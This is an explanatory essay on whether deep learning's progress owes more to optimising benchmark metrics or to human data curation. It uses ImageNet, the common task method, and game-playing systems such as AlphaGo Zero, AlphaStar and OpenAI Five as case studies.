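# Metric Optimisation and Human Data Curation in the Progress of Deep Learning

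## What counts as optimising a metric and what counts as human data work

Deep learning is a way of building software without writing out the rules. Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and an algorithm adjusts those numbers until the network handles a large set of examples well. People improve these systems in at least two ways. In metric optimisation, researchers pick a number that measures how well a system does and keep the changes that improve that number. In human data work, people collect, filter, write and label the examples, and write the instructions for doing so.

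ImageNet and ChatGPT seem to owe their success to opposite kinds of effort, the first to optimising a metric and the second to human data work. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people sorted by what they show. In the yearly contest built on it, research teams competed to name the contents of new photographs with the fewest errors. A neural network won in 2012, and the deep learning boom followed. For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI started from a network that could already continue a text. It had people write example answers and rank the network's own attempts, then trained the network further on both. Training on people's rankings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build language models, describes RLHF and similar methods as the de facto standard for the last stage of training.

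How much of deep learning's progress came from optimising a metric, and how much from people making data and revising it after seeing the results, depends a good deal on what "metric" and "data" mean.

### The basic terms

A **metric** is a number, computed by a fixed rule, for how well a system did. The commonest is an error rate: show a classifier 1,000 new photographs, count the 50 it gets wrong, and the error rate is 5%. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general form as

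$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $D_e$ is the set of test examples, $x_i$ is a photograph, $f(x_i)$ is the model's guess, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ is the rule for scoring one guess against one label (for an error rate, 0 if they match and 1 if they don't). Both kinds of work already appear in this formula. The rule $\ell$ is arithmetic, but for a photograph somebody had to look and write down $y_i$.

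The **training loss** is the number that the training algorithm reduces by adjusting the parameters. As Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, it can differ from the metric, and for image classifiers it usually does. An error rate gives the algorithm little information about how to adjust the parameters, because a tiny change in them usually changes none of the network's guesses. So engineers use something smoother, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network raises its probability for "spaniel" from 0.6 to 0.9 on a photograph of a spaniel, the loss on that photograph drops from 0.51 to 0.11, but the error rate stays the same because the guess was right both times.

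In reinforcement learning, a system acts and then receives a score, called the **reward**, which it learns to increase. A chess program might get 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

A **benchmark** is a shared dataset or set of tasks with a metric, which researchers use to compare systems. The textbook example is MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Systems have to identify the digit in each image, and a public leaderboard ranks them by their accuracy on images kept out of training. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that researchers now consider MNIST essentially solved. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a dataset with a metric becomes a benchmark only when a community takes it up.

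A **proxy** is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of an exam mark that stands for mathematical ability, and a more serious one from criminal justice. No dataset records who committed a crime, only who was arrested and convicted, which depends on whom the police were watching.

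The last two terms apply to chat assistants. A **demonstration** is an example answer that a person writes for a model to imitate, such as a polite email turning down an invitation. A **preference label** is a person's judgement of which of two or more outputs is better. For example, a labeller might read two poems about a goldfish and mark the one they like more. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* explains that developers use preferences when a question has no right answer. The related online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explicitly treats preference data as a proxy for what people want from an answer, which developers need because nobody can write down a loss function for it.

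### Training and steering, material and definition

"Optimising a metric" covers two activities that are easy to confuse. During training, the algorithm lowers the loss in a very long series of small steps, with no human decision in between. Between training runs, researchers use a score to decide whether to keep their latest change. The loss and the score can be the same measure or different ones, like the log-probability and the error rate in the spaniel example.

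What counts as optimising a metric affects how we assign credit for progress. Practically every deep learning system, including ChatGPT, lowers a loss during training. If "it came from optimising a metric" means only that, the claim applies to practically every system and can't explain why ImageNet and ChatGPT look so different. The disagreement is mostly about whether developers could guide their work by improving a score they trusted, or had to read outputs and use their judgement.

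Human data also has two uses. It supplies material to learn from, and it defines what counts as correct. A benchmark's hidden test labels serve only the second use, since no model should learn from them, yet they determine which model wins. Ordinary web text serves mostly the first. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that training a network to predict the next word freed training data from human annotation. People wrote the text, but the correct answer is whichever word came next, so no annotator has to choose it.

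More data gives a model more material to learn from, but it does not fix a badly defined target. Hardt and Recht argue that it makes matters worse, because a model with more data gets better at capturing the flawed target. Defining the target correctly can take expertise. ImageNet's categories include 118 breeds of dog, and researchers who later re-examined the labels had to consult the American Kennel Club about the hard ones.

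### How the common task method arose

Much of the history of using public scores to guide research comes from speech recognition and machine translation, well before deep learning. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, begins his account with a gap from 1975 to 1986, when US funders paid for no research in either field. He blames the gap on two attacks by John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs. Pierce led a sceptical report on machine translation in 1966, and in 1969 he wrote a much ruder piece on speech recognition, in which he accused the field of living off glamour and deceit. He complained that people built elaborate systems and nobody learned anything definite from them.

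The funding returned in 1986 through Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. He required that a neutral body, the standards institute NIST, score every group on the same data with a metric fixed in advance. Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, and some engineers doubted that measurement would help a hopeless project. But groups that had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and others took part without funding. Raji and colleagues, who draw on the same history, credit both Wayne and Fred Jelinek of IBM.

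The arrangement became known as the common task method. It combined a public dataset, an agreed metric, and open competition on hidden test data. Some of its elements were older. In the late 1950s Bill Highleyman collected handwritten characters for his doctoral thesis and mailed the dataset to other researchers, some of whom in effect competed on it. DARPA added the authority and the budget to make the method the norm.

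Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), and their accounts show how the change felt from inside. The older ones remembered a small field funded by DARPA grants with no deliverables, which one of them called "patient money". They judged a demonstration by whether it astonished the people watching. They date the rise of benchmarks later than Liberman does, to the late 1990s and early 2000s, after the 1993 release of the Penn Treebank, a body of English text whose grammatical structure people had marked by hand. One interviewee summed up DARPA's new attitude as "show me the metrics", but was describing the agency under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001. The most likely explanation is that the method took hold first in speech and translation and reached the rest of language research over the following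 fifteen years. These are recollections, though, and other interviewees did name Wayne.

They also disagreed sharply about whether steering research by metrics had been good for them. Many said that comparable results brought people together and helped the field drop elegant methods that didn't work. Others regretted that funders had abandoned ideas that scored badly at first, such as neural networks, which languished until about 2011. If they are right, steering by metrics held back the technique that later became its most prominent success.

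For the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, the contest is only one ingredient of three. The others are shared data and shared code that anyone can re-run. He works out what goes missing when a field has two of the three:

- With data and code but no challenge, there is no defined task. Researchers explore the data and report what they saw.
- With data and a challenge but no shared code, as in the Netflix competition to predict film ratings, nobody can build on the winner's methods.
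- With code and a challenge but no shared data, as in much clinical research, there is no common ground for comparison.

With all three in place, a researcher can re-run a rival's experiment within minutes of hearing about it and start changing it. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility and credits it with the speed of recent AI progress. He also thinks that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, the same conditions would have made some other technique similarly successful.

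Donoho marks this as his own opinion, and the evidence for it is thin. He compares whole fields, and clinical research differs from image recognition in many ways besides data sharing. His view fits the public ImageNet contest well, but it fits less well where companies keep their data and code private, a practice he notes and regrets.

### Hardt's iron rule

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the resulting norm the iron rule of machine learning. As *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) summarises it, any approach that improves performance on the benchmark is acceptable. The idea may come from neuroscience, a hunch or trying two hundred settings overnight, and nobody needs to approve of the reasoning behind it. Hardt adapted the phrase from the philosopher Michael Strevens, whose iron rule of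 science requires researchers to settle disputes by empirical test.

Statisticians advise keeping the test set hidden, because people who keep checking their score against the same data will end up fitting its quirks. Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and checked constantly, yet the practice worked. Hardt's explanation is that the exact scores are unreliable and don't carry over even between similar datasets, but the rankings mostly do. For example, popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. A benchmark can therefore show which of two methods is better even though its scores don't reliably measure how good either one is.

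The classic benchmarks came with a fixed training set that everyone used, so a better score had to come from a better method. Language models train on whatever their makers have gathered, so a better score may instead come from better data, or from data that happens to resemble the test. Hardt compares a model trained on such data to a student who crammed. Researchers can still use the iron rule to pick a winner, but they can no longer tell from the score whether it won because of its method or its data.

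Raji and colleagues worry instead about what the score stands for. The common task method began with narrow jobs like transcribing speech, where the test closely resembled the use. They object to applying it to vague abilities such as "language understanding", and cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers had tried to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any visible effect on botany or mycology. A chat assistant's job is far from narrow, since it has to do a bit of everything.

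### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to sort out who or what deserves the credit for a given system:

1. Which number went up or down, and who was optimising it: the training algorithm, the researchers, or both?
2. What did people make, choose or label?
3. What happened when developers held one side fixed and varied the other?
4. Did they judge improvement by a number, or by looking at what the system produced?

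The third matters most, because the others only show that some kind of work took place. Researchers call this kind of experiment an ablation, in which they remove or change one ingredient, keep the rest the same, and see what happens. Good ablations are scarce because few developers repeat an expensive training run just to find out which part of it mattered.

They also have to control for computing power, a third, large factor that can improve a metric considerably. Donoho estimates that the world's total computing budget has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, with a further 1,000-fold gain from better ways of organising computation. Those are rough guesses, but they cover the same years in which his three ingredients came together. Hardt notes that the training loss of language models falls predictably as data, parameters and computation grow together.

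The shares of progress credited to metric optimisation and to human data work won't add up to 100% either, because some gains depend on both. ImageNet's error rate can be measured only because people labelled the photographs, so every gain that researchers made by trying to lower it also depends on that labelling. In RLHF, the human data depends on optimisation, because developers turn preference labels into a reward and then use an algorithm to increase it.

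## ImageNet, a labelled dataset that became a contest

ImageNet started in 2009 as a collection of pictures without a contest. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) wanted to illustrate most English nouns with 500 to 1,000 photographs each, because the labelled datasets of the time were small. PASCAL VOC, the contest on which ImageNet's organisers modelled theirs, had 19,737 images of 20 kinds of object in 2010. ImageNet's contest began that year with about 1.46 million images of 1,000 kinds of object.

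### How people built the dataset

ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a tree. A husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. WordNet has around 80,000 noun groups. Using it saved the team from inventing categories and settled some ambiguities in advance, since a river bank and a high-street bank have separate entries.

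To find pictures, the team sent each group's words to several image search engines. These returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the team added more queries. WordNet defines a whippet as a small slender dog of greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected over 10,000 candidates per category on average, but only about 10% of image search results showed the right thing.

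The team hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, to filter out candidate pictures that did not show the right object. Each worker saw a batch of candidates next to the category's definition and a Wikipedia link, and picked the pictures that contained the object. Workers made mistakes and disagreed, especially about narrow categories, so several voted on each picture.

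The number of votes a picture needed depended on its category. At least ten people voted on each picture in an initial sample, and the team used their votes to calculate how reliable a given combination of yeses and noes was. Two yeses and no noes made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat. The team then collected votes on each remaining picture until it passed a fixed level of confidence. A picture of a Burmese cat might need five votes, far more than were needed to confirm that a picture showed a cat of any kind.

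*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. About 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers from 167 countries worked on the dataset, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*.

An independent group checked the pictures in 80 ImageNet categories and found that 99.7% matched their labels. Russakovsky and colleagues got the same figure after finding five errors in 1,500 of the contest's test images. Both checks counted a label as correct if it fitted the picture. Workers had answered a yes-or-no question about one category, and nobody asked them whether another category would have fitted just as well.

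Getting even that question right took several attempts. Russakovsky and colleagues recall that the first version of a labelling interface was always bad and usually unusable, and that workers found any ambiguity in a question. Their main advice after five years was to design such tasks very carefully and keep checking the results. This is **iterated data design**, in which people do human data work in rounds and revise each round after inspecting the last one's results. It's more often associated with chat assistants, but ImageNet's builders did it too, though they inspected the workers' answers rather than a model's output.

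### The contest and its scoring rule

The contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and followed the common task method. From 2012 on, each team received 1,281,167 labelled photographs for training and another 50,000 for checking its progress. The team then submitted predicted labels for 100,000 test photographs whose true labels the organisers kept secret.

The organisers also decided what the contest would test. They drew the original 1,000 categories at random and removed the obscure ones. In 2011 they added a task that required systems to locate the object in the picture, so they dropped categories like "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether systems could make fine distinctions.

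Scoring raised a problem, because each picture had only one label. A photograph of a strawberry and an apple might carry the label "strawberry", and a system that answered "apple" would be wrong through no fault of its own. Labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. So the organisers let each system give five answers per picture and counted it correct if any of them matched:

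$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j=1,\dots,5} d(c_{ij},\,C_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test pictures, $C_i$ is the label of picture $i$, $c_{i1}$ to $c_{i5}$ are the system's five answers, and $d$ is 0 if an answer matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. Taking the minimum means one match is enough. The limited budget for human labelling therefore shaped ImageNet's best-known metric. The organisers also tried top-1 error, which counts only the system's first answer, and a version that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three metrics ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5.

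Allowing five guesses did not completely remove the ambiguity. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the mistakes that GoogLeNet, Google's winning network of 2014, made on a sample of 1,500 pictures. About a quarter of these mistakes were on pictures that contained many objects, usually far more than five, with little to show which one the label referred to. On these pictures, some guesses counted as wrong may have correctly named other objects.

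Two annotators also took the ImageNet test. One practised on 500 pictures and then got 5.1% of the test pictures wrong, against GoogLeNet's 6.8% on the same sample. The other practised on only 100 and got 12.0% wrong, often because they hadn't considered the right category. Whether a network has beaten humans at ImageNet therefore depends a lot on how much practice the humans had.

### AlexNet and the sceptics

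The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed features. Researchers wrote procedures to summarise the edges, textures and colours in a picture, then trained a fairly simple classifier on the summaries. The 2010 winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%.

In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network now called AlexNet. It had 60 million parameters, took in raw pixel values and learned all its features from the labelled pictures. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that they trained it for about a week on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips originally made for video games. In their slides, they described the approach as "Entirely supervised" and added "More data = good". The training algorithm raised the average log-probability of the correct label, as in the spaniel example earlier,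 while the researchers compared designs by their error rates.

AlexNet's famous result is a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team also trained that entry on extra labelled pictures from the wider ImageNet collection. With only the contest's training set, they scored 16.4%. That is still a very large lead, and chance can't explain it, since the organisers' 99.9% confidence intervals were 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up.

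Many vision researchers had not expected this result. The winners recall in a prologue to a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that most of the field thought a vision system had to be carefully designed by hand. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on the grounds that such networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The ImageNet contest scored only a system's answers, so this objection had no effect on the scores.

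This account comes from the winners, who may remember the opposition as more united than it was, but the entry lists support it. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks like AlexNet. In 2014 it attracted 36 teams, and almost all of them used such networks. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014.

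The contest seems to have made results on the dataset more persuasive. All the entrants had the same training pictures and none had the test labels, so a sceptic could not attribute the result to better data or a conveniently chosen test. Someone might well have trained a similar network on ImageNet without the contest, but it seems less likely that nearly the whole field would have switched methods within two years.

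### Holding the data or the method fixed

The contest is also unusually good evidence of how much results can improve while the data stays fixed. Between 2012 and 2014 the training and test pictures didn't change, but the winning error fell from 16.4% to 6.7%. Better labels can't account for any of that drop, which came from better methods and more computing power. The effects of those two are hard to separate here. AlexNet's designers wrote that the network's size was limited by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and they expected better results simply from waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets.

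They did test some of their design choices one at a time. Spreading a larger network over two GPUs cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a one-GPU network whose convolutional layers were half as wide. Damping the strongest signals in a layer cut it by another 1.2 points, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring signals cut it by 0.3. None of these gains comes close to accounting for a lead of nearly ten points.

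Two other techniques let the network learn from a limited number of labels without memorising them. The team trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, which multiplied the training set by 2,048 without further labelling, although the copies were very similar. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each training step so that no neuron can rely on particular others. If either technique was left out, the network overfitted badly, even with 1.2 million labelled pictures. Earlier datasets had only tens of thousands, so AlexNet could hardly have succeeded on them.

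Extra data brought smaller gains once a team had the contest's training set. AlexNet's error fell by 1.1 points with the additional ImageNet pictures. Clarifai, the company that won in 2013, cut its error from 11.7% to 11.2% with outside data, and Orange Labs cut its error from 15.2% to 14.8% in 2014. These figures are for the teams' best entries in each category, so the entries may also have differed in other ways.

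Russakovsky and colleagues made a more careful comparison for object detection, a separate task in which systems had to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. The metric was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a system for finding objects while penalising false alarms and duplicates. The best score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, but the training set had grown too. They therefore looked for pairs of results in which mainly one thing had changed:

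| Method | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Amsterdam, 2013 version | 2013 training set replaced by the larger 2014 set | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| R-CNN, from Berkeley | 2013 training set replaced by the larger 2014 set | 31.4 | 34.5 |
| NEC, 2013 version | Pictures from the classification task added | 19.6 | 20.9 |
| University of Amsterdam, 2014 version | Pictures from the classification task added | 32.0 | 35.4 |
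| University of Amsterdam, 2014 training set | 2013 method replaced by the 2014 method | 26.3 | 32.0 |

More data added between one and four points, while a year's work on the method added nearly six. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that most of the 21-point rise came from better algorithms. I would draw a narrower conclusion, because the 2014 set had only about 15% more images and 38% more boxes. The table therefore compares one year's improvement in methods with one year's growth in data, and a tenfold increase in data might have produced a very different result.

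The quality of the data matters as well as the amount. In 2009 Deng and colleagues ran the same simple algorithm on ImageNet before and after workers had cleaned it. The algorithm shrank each picture to a thumbnail, found the 100 most similar thumbnails in the collection and classified the picture by counting their categories. It did better with the cleaned data, even though cleaning had removed most of the candidate pictures. They tested only 16 kinds of animal, and switching to a method that matched details in full-size pictures improved the results considerably more than cleaning did.

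### Building the test set again

By 2018 researchers had spent most of a decade trying to lower the error on the same pictures, so their models might simply have fitted the quirks of those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, using photographs from the same website and period, giving Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions and collecting at least ten votes per picture.

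Every network did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points of top-1 accuracy. The best one, from 2018, fell from 83% to 72%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to roughly five years of progress.

There are three possible reasons for such a drop, and Recht and colleagues write them as a sum:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

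$L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are a network's error rates on the old and new test sets. $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the error rates it would have on unlimited pictures collected in the old and new ways. The first bracket measures how far researchers have fitted their networks to the old test pictures, the second measures any systematic difference between the two collections, and the third measures random sampling error. With 10,000 pictures, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way, which is too small to matter much.

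To separate the other two explanations, they tested more than 60 systems from a decade of research, from a method older than AlexNet to the best networks of 2018. Later systems had generally been through more rounds of tuning on the old pictures. If that tuning had taught researchers little beyond those pictures, gains on the old test should have shrunk on the new one. Instead the top-1 accuracies lay close to a straight line:

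$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

A system that improved from 70% to 80% on the old pictures would improve from about 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones, a slightly larger gain. The ranking also barely changed. AlexNet came 64th on both tests, and the top system fell only to third. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to a difference between the two collections. They can't rule out that tuning lowered every system's score on the new pictures by about the same amount, since that would not have made later gains shrink.

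The difference probably lay in how often workers had picked each photograph as an example of its category. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of photographs and removed wrongly labelled pictures from each by hand. In the set behind the results above, an average of 73% of workers had picked each photograph, close to the 71% measured for the original pictures, and average top-1 accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. In the second set, the average was 85% of workers, and accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original. In the third, made of the photographs that workers picked most often, the average was 93%, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

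Changing how votes were counted could thus move the score by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks designed after AlexNet. All three sets consisted of correctly labelled photographs, so "83% accurate on ImageNet" partly reflects how easy the chosen pictures were. On each set, though, the new accuracies still increased linearly with the old ones.

### How much care the labels needed

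Model rankings that hold on new pictures might also hold when the labelling is much sloppier. Moritz Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems tested this with ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size and number of classes but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. The group selected pictures from a noisy web crawl using only the text of their captions, and nobody checked them by eye. Popular network designs still ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

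The group then proved that when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for comparing models is to collect one label per picture, even though many of those labels will be wrong. ImageNet's builders instead paid for repeated votes on each picture, especially in the hard categories.

Their care was still useful. The proof concerns which of two models is better, and measuring how often a model errs still requires correct labels. ImageNet's labels were also used for training, and in the 2009 experiment, cleaning them helped. But for picking the contest's winners, the dataset's size and the shared test may have mattered more than the accuracy of each label.

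Networks that did better on ImageNet usually also did better on other collections of images after being retrained on them, according to work by Kornblith and others that Recht and colleagues cite. According to *Datasets*, the contest data often enters real applications through such retraining, with developers first training a network on the 1,000 classes and then adapting it to their own categories.

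Russakovsky and colleagues predicted in 2014 that nobody would be able to obtain even one clean label for each image in a collection of billions, so systems would have to learn from weaker information, such as the tags users attach to their photographs. They thought testing might also have to change, with people judging a system's answers afterwards instead of writing down the correct ones beforehand.

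## Game-playing systems, with and without human games

ImageNet's builders had to pay people to check the label on every picture. Games need no such labels because their rules determine who won, and a computer can apply those rules almost instantly and get the same answer every time. A program can also play as many games as its owners can afford to run. If optimising a metric without human data can work in any field, it ought to work in games.

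DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, made an early case for this with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. The first version appeared in 2013 and a fuller one in 2015. For each screen $s$ and joystick move $a$, the network estimated $Q(s,a)$, the points that would eventually follow. After each move, the training algorithm shifted that estimate towards

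$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the points just gained, $s'$ is the next screen, and $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1, so that distant points count for less. Nobody showed DQN a human game. The 2015 version learned 49 games with a single design and a single group of settings, and it played many of them as well as a professional games tester.

Some Atari games award points in ones and others in thousands, so DQN's designers counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. DQN made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring anything. It started by pressing buttons at random, which almost never reaches the key, so it had almost no points to learn from.

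### AlphaGo's human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. A program cannot search all the possibilities, so it needs a way to pick out promising moves and judge who is ahead.

AlphaGo learned from human games and from games against itself. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of the moves in new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. The reward was the result of each game, so training made moves from won games more likely and moves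 from lost games less likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, whereas the best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11%.

Human games worked less well for teaching AlphaGo to judge who was ahead. A network trained on them memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The 30 million human positions came from only about 200,000 games, at roughly 150 moves a game. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the data contained far fewer than 30 million independent examples. The team therefore had AlphaGo's network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. A network trained on these positions had errors of 0.226 on them and 0.234 on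 new ones, so it had memorised very little.

The finished AlphaGo still relied on human play, because its look-ahead search worked better with candidate moves from the imitation network than with those from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

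### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Google DeepMind (2017) explained that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues add in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that such knowledge may limit how well a system can perform.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and improved by repeating a loop, whose parts ran side by side:

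1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, following promising lines of play and judging the positions they lead to. The moves it explores most often get the highest probabilities.
2. The program stores each position with those probabilities and the eventual winner.
3. The training algorithm adjusts a network to predict both, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
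4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

The loop works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network would choose on its own. The network improves by learning to imitate those moves, and a better network makes the next search stronger. The final version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

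The training loss for one position is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result (1 or −1) and $v$ is the network's prediction of it. $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the probabilities from the search, and $\mathbf{p}$ holds the network's own. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small, which discourages memorising. The algorithm minimised prediction errors, while a program used the win rate to choose which network to keep. No researcher was involved in that choice, although people had designed the loop.

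After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a similar method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Earlier chess programs had also been superhuman, but only after people had tuned them extensively. David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, have since cited such results to argue that AI should learn mainly from its own experience.

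AlphaGo Zero still depended on some human knowledge. Silver and colleagues report supplying the rules, an input shaped like the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They took the network's design from the best image recognition systems of the time. They also had to choose an exact scoring rule. The usual human rules don't clearly define the score if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position.

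### Predicting human moves and playing well

The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a collection of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. A second self-taught network, twice as deep and trained for 40 days, predicted only 51.3% of the moves but was by far the strongest of the three.

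Predicting human moves was thus a useful proxy for playing well, but only up to a point. In the original AlphaGo, small gains in prediction had brought large gains in strength. Past a certain level, a better player disagrees with people more often, and the metric counts each disagreement as an error. (The paper's text also credits the human-trained network with better predictions of who won professional games, but its own table shows the opposite, with errors of 0.207 for that network and 0.177 for the self-taught one.)

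This comparison is close to the ablation needed, since the network design stayed fixed while the source of the games changed. But the training targets changed too. The human-trained network learned to copy people's moves, while the self-taught one learned to copy the results of a search that kept improving. Self-play also took far more computation, with 1,600 simulations for every move. A fairer test of the value of human games might have trained a network on them first and then run the same self-play loop.

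AlphaGo Master used the same self-play training loop and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human data and relied on handcrafted features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, then lost 89–11 to a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. The match shows that, with enough self-play, AlphaGo Zero could do without both human data and handcrafted features, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the human games because the features also differed.

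The 100–0 win came from better network design as well as self-play. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same 2 million self-play games. Switching to the newer kind of image network added over 600 rating points, and using one network for both choosing moves and judging positions added about another 600. Better design thus produced large gains on fixed data, as it had on ImageNet.

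### StarCraft and the problem of exploration

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, without seeing most of what their opponent is doing. A good opening may take dozens of steps in the right order, and its benefit may not appear for minutes. A system that starts with random actions is about as unlikely to find such an opening as DQN was to find the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

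DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games. In January, Google DeepMind (2019) reported that an agent trained by imitation alone beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games, which put it at around the gold level for human players. The team then trained a league of agents, all descended from imitators, against one another. By October, Google DeepMind (2019) reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server.

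Human games also guided AlphaStar's later training. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the system received a summary of a strategy sampled from human play, such as the order in which a player put up buildings. This encouraged it to keep practising a range of human strategies instead of settling on whichever was winning at the time. In ablations that varied the amount of human data, agents trained without any were much weaker.

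That experiment shows that AlphaStar needed human games, given its method and budget, but it doesn't rule out mastering StarCraft without them. In StarCraft, as in Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so a program that searched widely enough might eventually discover the good openings for itself.

### Designers behind the score

OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The system learned by self-play, without recorded human games, and beat the reigning world champions in 2019.

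Winning was only part of OpenAI Five's reward. Staff who knew Dota 2 listed things that usually help a team, such as collecting gold, killing opponents and damaging towers, and assigned points to each. They deducted points for dying. They also wrote fixed rules for a few decisions, including which items to buy. When OpenAI trained a simpler one-against-one system on wins and losses alone, it learned far more slowly and levelled off at a lower standard. The points drew on human knowledge of the game and gave the system something to learn from long before it could win, as recorded human games had done for AlphaStar.

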